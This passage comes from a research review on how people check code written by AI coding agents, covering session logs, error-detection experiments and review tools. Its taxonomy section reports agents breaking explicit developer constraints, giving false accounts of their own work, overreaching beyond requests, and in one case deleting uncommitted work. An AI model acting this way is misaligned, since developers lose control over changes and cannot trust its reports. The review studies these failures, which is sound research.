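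The AI judges also assigned the user in each session a type. "Expert nitpickers" keep the same goal and correct details of how the agent pursues it. "Vague requesters" give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent, while "mind changers" alter the goal partway through. Expert nitpickers were the most common and accounted for 37% of the sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. One would expect this from developers working on their own projects. The judge's labels matched the researchers' only 69% of the time, and it was instructed to prefer "expert nitpicker" over "other" whenever a user made specific technical demands.

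Most sessions reached an acceptable result, though users often had to correct the agent along the way. The judges scored each session from 0 to 100 for success, and 87.5% scored 50 or more. In one of the failures, the agent kept changing the wrong setting for an animation even though the user repeatedly pointed out the mistake.

### What happened to the agent's code

Of the lines that agents produced, 59.4% reached a commit. Agents replaced about 8%, typically after the user had objected, and people left out about 30%. These figures cover only the 48% of sessions in which the researchers could trace lines reliably. They also checked 100 deletions by hand to see whether the code had moved elsewhere, and in 92 cases it had not reappeared in any form.

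The share that reached commits was 44.3% in the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026. Agents may have improved, but the collection also changed, with more than three times as many projects and a drop in Claude Code's share of sessions from 85% to 69%.

The table divides sessions by who wrote the committed code. Baumann and colleagues call the last group "vibe coding", a label based on authorship alone.

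| | Humans wrote all of it | Humans and agent both wrote some | Agent wrote at least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent's lines that reached a commit | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median cost per 100 committed lines | $1.33 | $0.92 | $2.71 |
| Median time per 100 committed lines | 7.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| New security findings per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

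Users kept more of the agent's work when it wrote nearly everything. The agent may have done better in those sessions, or the users may have looked less carefully, and the researchers say they cannot tell which from the data. Users pushed back at about the same rate in all three groups, so those who left the writing to the agent still objected often, though they could have done so after running the program without reading its code.

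The higher cost in those sessions also needs careful interpretation. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the purpose of the prompts and the type of project. But the time figures leave out work the person did before and after the session, such as planning or fixing the code by hand. A session in which the human wrote most of the code may look short because much of the work took place outside it.

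For the security figures, Baumann and colleagues used Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns. They ran it on each project before and after a commit and counted the new warnings. Commits written almost entirely by agents added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, nearly four times the rate for commits written entirely by people. In every group, commits introduced more problems than they fixed.

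A warning may flag code that an attacker could not exploit. A third of the warnings came from a single rule, which flags automated GitHub workflows that refer to an outside component by a label whose contents can change. Another 13% concerned file paths built from unchecked input in JavaScript. The rate for all commits was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, which suggests that human-only commits supplied most of the lines. If people had added large copied libraries or data files in those commits, the extra lines would lower the rate even if people did not write safer code. The difference between the groups is large enough to take seriously, but it does not measure how the rate would change if the same developer wrote the same feature with and without AI.

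### What users complained about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* looks more closely at what goes wrong. It combines the April release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers exported with another tool, SpecStory, and posted on GitHub. It defines "misalignment" as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and listed possible episodes. A second pass discarded almost half of them. In some, the model had flagged behaviour that the developer did not mind. In others, it had attributed errors to the agent without seeing files or actions missing from the log. Two experts checked a sample of 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of the sample genuine.

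The researchers sorted the episodes into seven main categories. The table shows the percentage of episodes in each category for all sessions, for agents built into a code editor, and for agents that run from a command line. An episode can belong to more than one category, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Category | What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
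| Developer constraint violation | Broke an explicit rule or limit | 38.3 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| Misread developer intent | Acted on a wrong reading of the request | 27.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Gave a false account of its work | 22.6 | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.8 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| Wrong project diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or the cause of a fault | 11.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
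| Self-initiated overreach | Did more than the user asked | 10.2 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| Operational execution error | Ran a malformed or misdirected command | 2.9 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The largest category has little to do with unclear requests. In one example, a developer asked for a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent built a whole data migration system. Misread intent is closer to the ambiguity Lahiri describes. For example, a developer who asked for "pagination" wanted separate pages with navigation controls, but the agent produced a page that loaded more content as the user scrolled.

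The AI judge attributed 36% of all episodes to a failure to follow a clear instruction and 15% to an unclear or incomplete one, and could not identify a cause in 27%. These attributions are rough, since the judge matched the experts' labels for causes 72% of the time. Ambiguity may also matter more than the 15% suggests. When an agent misreads a vague request, the result can look fine, and users who don't notice the mistake leave no complaint for the researchers to find. Violations of an explicit instruction are easier to notice because the developer can check the result against it.

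In 90.5% of episodes, the only visible harm was that the developer lost time or trust. The researchers found only 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. A resolution was visible in the log in only 9% of episodes, partly because users tend to report failures but not confirm repairs. Of those resolutions, 91% came after the user pushed back, and 3% came from the agent correcting itself unprompted.

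Editor sessions had about 13 episodes per 100 user turns, compared with 5 in command-line sessions. However, damage caused by command-line agents was more likely to affect something beyond the code, such as a live website or the project's version history. Developers often give command-line agents broader tasks with less supervision, which may explain both differences. Editor and command-line users also used different agents for different work, so the choice of tool may not be the cause. When the researchers compared only SpecStory sessions, they found differences in the same direction.

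The command-line figure of about one turn in 20 and the 46% from SWE-chat measure different things, even though more than two-thirds of the second study's command-line sessions came from SWE-chat. The second study counted episodes, each of which may include several complaints about the same problem, and discarded any claim that the log did not clearly support. It also looked for breakdowns in the collaboration, whereas the 46% includes turns in which the user simply changes direction.

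Estimates of how often agents make false claims vary for similar reasons. The study's 22.6% works out at about 18 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting per 100 sessions. An analysis by Transluce, cited by Baumann and colleagues, found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The larger figure includes cases where the agent announced a fix and the user's next message said the feature was still broken. The agent could have made an honest mistake because it had not tested its work, but its report is just as misleading to someone who relies on it.

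Trouble also tended to recur within a project. A session had a 52% chance of containing an episode if the previous session did, compared with 34% if it did not. This may be because some projects are harder or because some project owners are quicker to complain.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per user turn fell significantly. This may be because agents improved, or because command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn, became more common in the later months. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of the episodes, while constraint violations made up a growing share in both kinds of tool. Inaccurate self-reporting also grew as a share overall, but the rise was not statistically significant within either kind of tool. A category's share can grow even as it becomes rarer, if the other categories fall faster. The researchers suggest that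 training may reward working code more than following a user's rules, because tests can more easily measure whether code works.

### Corrections outside the conversation

All these counts depend on the user saying something to the agent. A programmer can also fix the code and move on. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, looked for such repairs in 4,550 pull requests by agents across 81 open-source projects. They studied logging statements, which are lines that make a program record what it is doing so that engineers can trace faults later. (These are part of the program and have no connection with the session logs.)

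Humans made 72.5% of the repairs to agent-generated logging code. They mostly made these repairs in later commits instead of asking for changes during review, and the researchers call them "silent janitors". One reason may be that agents failed to comply with 67% of the requests to add or improve logging. The 72.5% is a share of the repairs, so it does not measure how many pull requests needed one. Developers may also repair logging silently more often than other code because a program with poor logging can still pass all its tests. They may have given some instructions in private channels that the researchers could not see.

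SWE-chat shows signs of the same behaviour on a larger scale. Developers left out about 30% of the lines that agents wrote, which they can do without telling the agent. Some of those lines were probably experiments that nobody meant to keep, and others may have contained faults that never came up in the conversation. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, developers announced that they were taking over in about 6% of the visible resolutions, and the researchers think the true figure is higher because people often take over without saying so.

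Someone who cannot edit code, like the shop manager, has to complain, put up with the fault or give up. The two large collections contain little or no evidence about how such people choose. Both come from developers who publish their sessions, and about 16% of SWE-chat comes from the project of Entire.io, the company that makes the logging tool. The percentages describe these developers, and more sessions from the same kind of user would not show whether beginners or company employees behave the same way.

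SWE-chat also misses abandoned sessions, because it captures a session only if the user commits something afterwards. The recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues estimate that this average would fall to 51.2 if users had abandoned 30% of all sessions and each of those deserved a score of zero.

Logs also cannot show an error that the user missed, like the one in the manager's sales total. To measure how often people accept a wrong program, researchers must know where the error is before the user starts looking.

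## Experiments on whether people notice errors

### Business users searching for flaws

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave marketing and sales professionals a series of AI-written data analyses and asked them to list the shortcomings of each. The researchers had already found at least one flaw in every analysis. The participants had never worked as programmers or data scientists, but they all had degrees and used marketing data at work at least once a month.

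The model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote code for each task and revised it until it ran without errors. It then explained its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw only this explanation, which the researchers had corrected by hand wherever it misdescribed the code or was too technical. Ordinary users don't get that help, so a faulty explanation may also mislead them.

Ten people took the first survey. A highlighted note on every task warned them that the AI often made mistakes and that some were hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticizing it. Each earned $8, and the three who did best got another $6.

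All eight tasks used the same 27 weeks of data from an invented television company. The table gives one flaw for each task, whether Virk and Liu considered it safety-critical (likely to cause a poor decision if nobody noticed it), and what a reader could use to spot it.

| Task | Example of a flaw | Safety-critical | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add variables that help predict sales | Left out the delayed effect of marketing | No | Technical or marketing knowledge |
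| Choose the best model for predicting sales | Judged the models by an error score that is hard to interpret | Yes | Technical knowledge or general critical thinking |
| Adjust the factors that drive sales to maximize them | "Optimized" a competitor's online advertising, which the company doesn't control | Yes | Marketing knowledge |
| Find the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tested only $1,000 | Yes | Technical knowledge or general critical thinking |
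| Explain why similar marketing led to different sales | Noted that outside factors mattered but did not discuss any, such as holidays | No | Technical or marketing knowledge |
| Find what drives growth over several weeks | Compared sales only with the same week's marketing | Yes | Technical knowledge |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignored holidays | No | Marketing knowledge |
| Estimate the effect of more promotions | Assumed that each extra promotion helps as much as the last | Yes | Technical or marketing knowledge |

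Participants did not find any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the safety-critical ones. Many of the flaws that were found were each noticed by only one person. A lack of technical knowledge cannot fully explain this, because about 72% of the flaws participants identified involved technical content. They had more trouble applying what they knew to an unfamiliar analysis. For example, most did not notice that an explanation of sales peaks ignored the time of year, though seasonal sales are a basic idea in marketing.

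Participants were better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions. In the first task, nobody named the variables that the AI should have added. A reader can find an explicit mistake by questioning each statement in the explanation, but to notice an omission they have to think of something the explanation doesn't mention. The error in the shop manager's sales report could be an explicit mistake or an omission, depending on how the explanation is worded. "Skips every order with a refund" states the faulty rule, while "adds up last week's orders, leaving out refunds" leaves the manager to think of partly refunded orders.

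### Clearer steps and listed alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that readers missed the AI's decisions because they were buried in paragraphs, or accepted them because they couldn't think of other options. They tested both ideas in a second survey, with 18 new participants and new AI responses. Each person assessed four analyses divided into clearly separated steps, and four that also listed two alternatives for each step. Nine people saw each version of each task.

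With the clearer steps, people noticed only one flaw substantially more often, the pricing analysis that tested a single price. Eight of nine people noticed it when the steps were separate, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the alternatives were added, only four of nine noticed it. With groups this small, a difference at least as large as that between eight and four would occur by chance about 13% of the time even if the alternatives had no effect (by Fisher's exact test, a calculation added here). The comparison with the first survey is weaker still, because the participants and the AI's responses were both different.

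The alternatives were often technical, such as replacing one statistical model with another, and may have distracted readers from simple flaws like the single price. On four other tasks, however, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws, even though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that the lists of alternatives may have encouraged more critical thinking, but they call this early evidence.

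Only some people could tell when an alternative was better than the AI's choice, and neither professional experience nor time spent on the task explained the difference. In the acceptance model, a longer review catches more errors, but this may not be true for people who don't know what to look for.

Participants might have done better in their own jobs, with familiar data and charts, which several asked for. One chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". But they might also have done worse, because few people at work get a warning with every answer or a bonus for finding mistakes.

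### Programmers, security and confidence

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 47 people who could read code. Most were students, and all knew they would be solving security-related problems. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them access to Codex, an early OpenAI code model, while the other 14 worked without AI. Both groups could search the web.

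| Task | Correct, with AI | Correct, without AI | Secure, with AI | Secure, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 67% | 79% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 55% | 64% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 45% | 35% | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 52% | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas, in C | 15% | 21% | 21% | 14% |

The AI group wrote fewer secure answers than the other group on four of the five tasks, but on average rated their own answers as more secure on every task. Within the AI group, people whose answers were secure trusted the assistant less. On the file task, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 for people whose answers were insecure. Most of the secure answers differed considerably from anything the AI had suggested.

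The evidence that AI made the code less secure is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The group without AI was so small that each person accounts for about seven percentage points of its results. Some comparisons on single tasks were statistically significant, but none remained so after the researchers adjusted for experience and corrected for multiple tests. The combined result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

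Later experiments have not clearly reproduced the effect. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 159 developers recruited through a freelancing site, who were asked to build a small web application and pay attention to security. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. Among those whose applications worked, the average security scores out of 5 were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version, and the differences were not statistically significant. Developers with more programming experience scored higher, but those who reported security experience did not.

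Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers do one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. Copilot helped them write working code but did not significantly improve its security. Only two developers mentioned security in their prompts, and many did not recognize that their finished code was insecure, even though they knew the researchers would assess it.

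These experiments leave it unclear whether AI makes code less secure, but they show more consistently that programmers overlook security problems. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 developers, most of whom said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. None mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two noticed security problems without a hint.

Jost and Mousavi's participants used a chatbot and a coding assistant, rather than handing a whole project to an agent. No one seems to have directly repeated Perry's experiment yet with the agents of 2025 and 2026. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* covers agents, through 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers. It describes how developers keep control of the work, but not how many errors they miss.

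### Who says they check

Fawzy and colleagues surveyed non-developers, novices and professionals about what they do, but did not test whether they find errors. In February 2026, the researchers used Prolific, an online research platform, to recruit people who vibe code. After they excluded incomplete or implausibly fast responses, 54 people remained in each group. Participants rated statements about their motives, experiences, views of code quality and checking habits on a five-point agreement scale. The researchers based the statements on *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), their earlier review of 101 blog posts, forum discussions and similar sources, which found that people often skipped testing and trusted AI output uncritically.

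The three groups tended to agree that the code was useful for prototypes but often flawed, and that it could look right but behave wrongly. About 45% of professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. Non-developers were the only group in which anyone said they never checked it. Fawzy and colleagues call this a possible "perception–action gap", meaning that people at every level know about the risks but differ in their ability to deal with them.

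In all three groups, the median response was 4 both to "I test or review AI-generated code carefully before using it" and to "I usually run the code once to see if it works". Some people may do both, but others may count the single run as the careful test. Running code is probably especially common in this sample, since the researchers define vibe coding partly as judging a program by running it. People may also exaggerate how careful they are.

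### What a successful run shows

Running a program is a good way to find some errors. *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,666 requests to Codex by 33 beginners aged 10 to 17. The learners ran the resulting code after 60% of the requests, and 29% of those runs produced an error or the wrong behaviour. In 63 cases, they submitted the AI's code without running it.

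Running a program helps only if the user can tell whether the result is right. One exercise was to generate a random number and count its digits. Codex wrote a program that displayed the count but not the number, so learners couldn't check the count. Of the 11 learners who had simply copied the exercise into the prompt, only two successfully added code to show the number.

| Kind of error | What an ordinary run shows | Example |
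|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid code | Usually a crash or an error message | Codex left out the line that loads Python's random-number tools |
| Wrong result that the user can recognize | The mistake itself | A button does nothing |
| Wrong result that the user cannot check | A plausible answer | The shop manager's sales total |
| Failure on unusual input | Nothing wrong | A budgeting app works until someone enters a negative amount |
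| Security weakness | Nothing wrong | A program meant to open files from one folder can be tricked into opening others |
| Unsuitable method | A finished analysis | The pricing analysis tests only $1,000 |

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that functional and stability bugs were reported most often. Running the code can reveal many of these bugs, because they cause wrong behavior or crashes. But researchers can also find and report bugs more easily when they show up as the code runs, so we can't tell from the review what share of all errors running the code would catch.

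Security weaknesses are much harder to find by running the code. One of Perry's participants ran tests on the AI's code for signing messages, saw them pass and submitted an insecure answer. In the file task, the AI's solutions often checked only that a file's address began with "/safedir", the permitted folder. An address such as "/safedir/../private" passes that check, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so it leads outside the folder. The program opens ordinary files correctly, so someone who tries only those would see nothing wrong.

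In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, 138 of the 159 applications worked. About 95% of those had a weakness that could let another website send unwanted requests in a logged-in user's name. The rate was almost the same with and without AI.

How much a successful run says about a program can be written as a formula. Let a be the share of programs that are correct, and r the share of wrong programs that still run without a visible fault. If every correct program runs, the chance that a running program is correct is

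a / (a + (1 − a)r)

Suppose 60% of programs are correct. If one in five wrong programs runs cleanly, about 88% of the programs that run cleanly are correct. If half of the wrong ones run cleanly, the figure is 75%. If all of them do, it is still 60%, so a clean run gives the user no evidence that a program is correct.

Agents can push r towards its maximum because they often run the code themselves and fix whatever breaks. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes agents that choose an application's security settings, in code that often nobody reads, and keep working until the application runs. Some of the repairs make the program correct, which raises a. But most programs that would have crashed are fixed before the user opens them, so another ordinary run adds little evidence that the program is correct. For example, the code behind all eight analyses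 in Virk and Liu's material ran without an error, but every analysis had a flaw.

### Whether better models make up for poor checking

Llama 3.1 70B and Codex are well behind current models, and better models should leave fewer errors to find. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) had an agent write new versions of existing human-written utility programs, then tested both on random input. The agent's programs were typically as reliable as the latest human versions, and often more so. This is good evidence about failures on unexpected input, which an ordinary run would miss. But random input mostly reveals crashes and freezes, and would not show that a program does something other than what the user wanted. Standard utilities also have a much clearer purpose than most programs users ask for.

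If 90% of drafts were correct, someone who accepted every draft unread would end up with a wrong program 10% of the time, compared with 25% for the quick reviewer in the acceptance model, who worked from weaker drafts. A user who often misses errors may therefore gain more from a model that writes better drafts than from learning to review.

Better models don't help the user tell which programs are wrong. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, if better models first eliminate the crashes and obvious mistakes that users notice most easily. People may also check less. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) states that developers are reviewing a shrinking share of agents' changes. It also gives a survey figure that 68% of more than 15,000 professional developers use coding agents daily at work, but this doesn't measure how closely they read the code.

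The total number of errors also depends on how much software people make. If the error rate falls by three-quarters but people accept four times as many programs, they end up with as many faulty ones as before.

None of these experiments measures whether people become better or worse at finding errors as models improve. Jost and colleagues came closest by comparing free and paid versions of Gemini, but they scored the finished applications and did not record which of the AI's errors the developers noticed and corrected.

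## Experiments on tools that make review easier

People who overlook errors in a whole program may do better when asked a smaller question about it. Researchers have tried showing users one example of a program's behaviour at a time, restating the program in plain language, and handing the review to another AI system. Most of these experiments used programmers or simulated users, so they provide little evidence about people who cannot read code.

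### One example at a time

TiCoder, the tool that shows users candidate tests, dates from 2022, when Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, described it as a way to find out which of several programs the user meant. It works on single functions, which are named pieces of a program that take an input and return a result. The procedure has six steps:

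1. The user describes the function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records which ones pass.
4. It selects the test that divides the candidates most evenly and shows it to the user.
5. The user says whether the test matches what they meant, or that the question makes no sense for this function. In one version, the user can also supply the right answer.
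6. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the reply, then returns to step 4.

At the end, the user gets a ranked list of the remaining programs, along with the tests they approved. They can rerun those tests whenever someone changes the program.

To choose a test, TiCoder counts how many of the remaining candidates pass it (p) and how many fail it (f), and calculates

min(p, f) / max(p, f)

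An even split scores 1, because either reply then removes half the candidates. A test on which all the candidates agree scores 0.

Lahiri illustrates this with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." In one test, the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 should give 2, 3. In another, 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. Suppose the model wrote the five candidates below, which are invented to show the arithmetic.

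| Candidate | What it returns | 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each shared number once, in the order of the first list | 2, 3 | 2 |
| B | Each shared number once, sorted | 2, 3 | 2 |
| C | Every item of the first list that also appears in the second | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| D | One item for each matching pair | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| E | Every number in either list, once | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |

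The test with repeated numbers scores 2/3, since two candidates pass it and three fail. The other test scores only 1/4, so TiCoder asks about the repeated numbers first. The user wants each shared number once and answers no, which removes C and D. The remaining test now scores 1/2, and a yes removes E. The user decided whether to keep duplicates with one reply and did not have to read any code.

A and B both remain, although for a pair of unsorted lists A would return 3, 1 and B would return 1, 3. Neither test reveals this difference because both use lists already in order. TiCoder can prompt the user about an ambiguity only if the model has generated a test that exposes it.

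TiCoder also relies on the candidates disagreeing. When a model settles on one wrong reading, as in the collapse that Richter and Papadakis found, every test scores 0, and TiCoder has no basis for choosing a test that would reveal the mistake. If it happens to show such a test anyway, the user's "no" eliminates every candidate, which at least warns the user clearly that something is wrong.

### Programmers using TiCoder

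In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder with 15 people who could program. Most were PhD students and the others worked at Microsoft, though Lahiri later called the participants professional developers.

Each participant judged AI-written solutions to three short Python problems, using a different assistant for each. For every problem, the researchers had prepared five programs, four of them wrong. One assistant showed all five. Another first asked the participant to accept or reject two tests and removed the programs that conflicted with the replies. A third gave only the input of each test and asked the participant for the output. Participants then picked the correct program or said that none was correct. They could run the programs but not edit them.

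| | No questions | Accept or reject a test | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 5 min 28 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 14 s |
| Self-reported cognitive load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

People who accepted or rejected tests were right about twice as often as those who got no questions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). The improvement for people who supplied outputs was not significant, and neither were the differences in time. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the mental effort that participants reported.

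Some of the gain probably came from having fewer programs to compare, since participants who answered the questions correctly saw three or four programs instead of five. The researchers also chose tests that each ruled out one or two of the wrong programs, and included a correct program in every set. Someone using TiCoder on their own problem has no guarantee of either.

A user's wrong answer can lead TiCoder to discard a correct program. This happened with a problem that asked for the smallest number, counting from 0, missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it, and they consider an option to skip questions essential.

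TiCoder's user still has to know the right result for each small case, as the shop manager probably would for a partly refunded order. But the study's tests were written in Python, and users had to read or run code to choose among the remaining programs. The study did not test a version for people who cannot program, which would need to put the questions in ordinary language and choose the final program for them.

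### TiCoder with simulated answers

In other experiments, researchers answered TiCoder's questions using a benchmark's correct solutions instead of human participants, and counted how often TiCoder's top-ranked program passed the benchmark's hidden tests. In 2022, Lahiri and colleagues found that Codex's success rate on MBPP rose by 22 percentage points after one question and 38 after five. On HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, it rose by 25 and 54 points.

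Fakhoury and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with seven models. Their paper's summary gives an average gain of about 46 points after five questions, but the detailed results average about 34 points (calculated for this report) across the seven models and two benchmarks, even when the simulated user supplies correct outputs. The GPT-4 models, the strongest tested, gained 16 to 22 points because they had fewer failures to correct.

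Answering one well-chosen question could help a user about as much as writing several tests by hand. One version of GPT-4 solved 67% of MBPP problems unaided, 78% when the request included one of the benchmark's tests, and 81% when it included all of them. With TiCoder, it solved 82% after a single accept-or-reject reply.

Some of TiCoder's questions do not help it narrow down the candidate programs. For a function that calculated a proportion of zeros, its highest-ranked test used an empty list. The intended function cannot handle an empty list, so the simulated user replied that the question made no sense, and TiCoder could not discard any candidates.

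These figures are an upper limit for the models tested, since the simulated user never makes a mistake. TiCoder also selects only from programs the model has written, so with that version of GPT-4 it could not exceed 87% on MBPP, the share of problems for which the model wrote at least one correct program in 100 attempts. Generating 100 versions is affordable for a short function but would be expensive for a whole application. Lahiri lists this as an unsolved problem.

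### Plain-language restatements

An example shows what a program does with one input, while a restatement gives the rule it follows for all inputs. If the user can edit the restatement, they can correct the program without touching the code. In PInG, a tool from 2025, the restatement takes the form of comments, the notes programmers place beside code for human readers. The user reviews the comments line by line and changes any that are wrong, and a model revises the code to match.

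A restatement helps only if it is accurate and the reader notices the important line. A model that summarizes a program may leave out the detail that makes the program wrong. The business users in Virk and Liu's study missed many flaws even when the explanations had been corrected, and making the steps clearer helped little.

*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) presents a system meant to solve both problems. The system takes its name from literate programming, Donald Knuth's 1984 idea that programmers should write programs primarily for people to read.

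Before building it, they examined about 200 errors from each of two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on difficult Python tasks. Two experienced programmers judged that readers could recognize 82% to 83% of the errors from a plain-language account of the program. Between 44% and 47% of those errors arose because the request left something unspecified. Most of the errors that such an account would not reveal involved details of Python or its libraries (ready-made code that a program can call).

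The system works as follows:

1. A model writes the program in Python, including some rules that the program should obey.
2. Fixed translation rules turn the code into restricted English. A model fills in descriptions of library calls and other fragments that the rules cannot make readable.
3. The system breaks the request into separate requirements and links each one to the lines of the account that seem to carry it out.
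4. A model looks for mismatches, such as a requirement with no matching line, a step nobody asked for, or a choice the request left open.
5. The user sees the suspicious lines with a question about each. They can accept the suggested correction, keep the line or explain what they meant.
6. A model changes the code, and the system updates the account.
7. Once the user has approved the account, automated tools check the library calls and search for inputs that break the stated rules. Any failure goes back to the model for repair.

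Fixed rules produce most of the account, so it should reflect the program more faithfully than a free-form summary. But Yuan and colleagues did not measure its accuracy separately, and the descriptions of library calls still depend on a model.

For the shop manager's report, the account might contain a line such as "for each order, if order.refunded = 0, add order.value to total". The system could link this line to "leave out refunds" and prompt the manager to decide whether to exclude partly refunded orders entirely. The manager could then correct the £500 error without having already thought of partial refunds. If the system failed to flag the line, the manager would have to find it in the full account.

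### Testing the restatements on people

Eight people took part in the main user study, four professional programmers and four with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks that GPT-5.4's first program had failed to solve, using four tools: verifiable literate programming, TiCoder, PInG and ClarifyGPT, which asks the user about the request before writing code. Nobody saw the same task twice, so each tool had only 16 attempts, two per task.

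Verifiable literate programming had the best balance of correct programs and user time on the longer tasks, but noticeably slowed people down on the short ones. Participants rated it highest for finding problems, understanding the program and feeling confident enough to use it. They also found it less laborious than TiCoder or PInG. However, confidence is weak evidence of good judgement, since participants in Perry and colleagues' study also felt confident about insecure code.

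Yuan and colleagues discuss the two groups' results together. Each of the four inexperienced people used each tool on two tasks, so separate results for them would be based on only eight attempts per tool and would be very uncertain.

The main figures come from a much larger experiment with simulated users. A language model with access to the correct solution answered the questions, but it could not offer fixes that nobody had asked about. Success rates rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Human judges scored the simulated replies about as highly as those of real users. However, unlike the simulated user, which already had the answers, real users may not have decided what they want until they see the question.

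| | General programming tasks | Trading strategies from finance papers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per task, GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 86.1 |
| Questions per task, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.9 | 11.6 |
| Questions that led to a change in the code | 64–66% | 55% |
| Tokens per task | 27,000–32,000 | 291,000–337,000 |

(A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which AI companies charge for text.)

Eighty-six questions about one program is a lot to answer, particularly when nearly half lead to no change. A person could get tired and start approving suggestions without reading them, but a simulated user does not get tired. Asking fewer questions also has a drawback, since DeepSeek generated fewer and left more errors in place.

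Some failures remained even with correct answers. One task's hidden test required a particular way of recording removed files that the request did not mention, so the system had nothing to compare that requirement with. In other cases, the user identified the fault but the model failed to repair it. The finance tasks also involved specialist errors, such as using information that would not have been available at the time of a trade.

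The user does not need to know Python for this, but must be able to understand conditions, formulas and names such as "order.refunded". They also need to know their own requirements in detail. A shop manager may be able to decide how to treat a partial refund, but a sound trading strategy requires knowledge of finance that a readable account does not provide.

### Planted errors and AI reviewers

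An AI reviewer is a second model that examines the program and accepts or rejects it, so the user doesn't have to read code, tests or a restatement. Zietsman (2026) argues that this is circular if the reviewer is given only the code, because it can then check whether the code looks sensible but not whether it does what the user wanted. He also expects models with similar training to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss half of all errors, a quarter get past both when the misses are independent, but half still do when both reviewers miss the same ones.

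He tested the argument in March 2026 with three sets of five short Python functions, each containing one deliberate error. In the first set, the errors were familiar programming mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule. Claude reviewed each function five times without a specification and found the error every time.

The second set of errors broke rules from particular professions. At first, comments in the code stated those rules, so Claude had a specification to compare the code with. Zietsman then replaced the comments with neutral ones and ran the reviews again. Claude still found three of the errors every time, because the code contained other clues. It found an error in company share calculations in four of five reviews. It never found the error in how a function estimated interest rates between two known values. In all five reviews of that function, it raised a different concern and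 declared the calculation correct.

For the third set, he compared four reviewers. The table shows how many of five reviews found each error.

| Rule that the function got wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| The start of the gas-trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
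| The check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity charges | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

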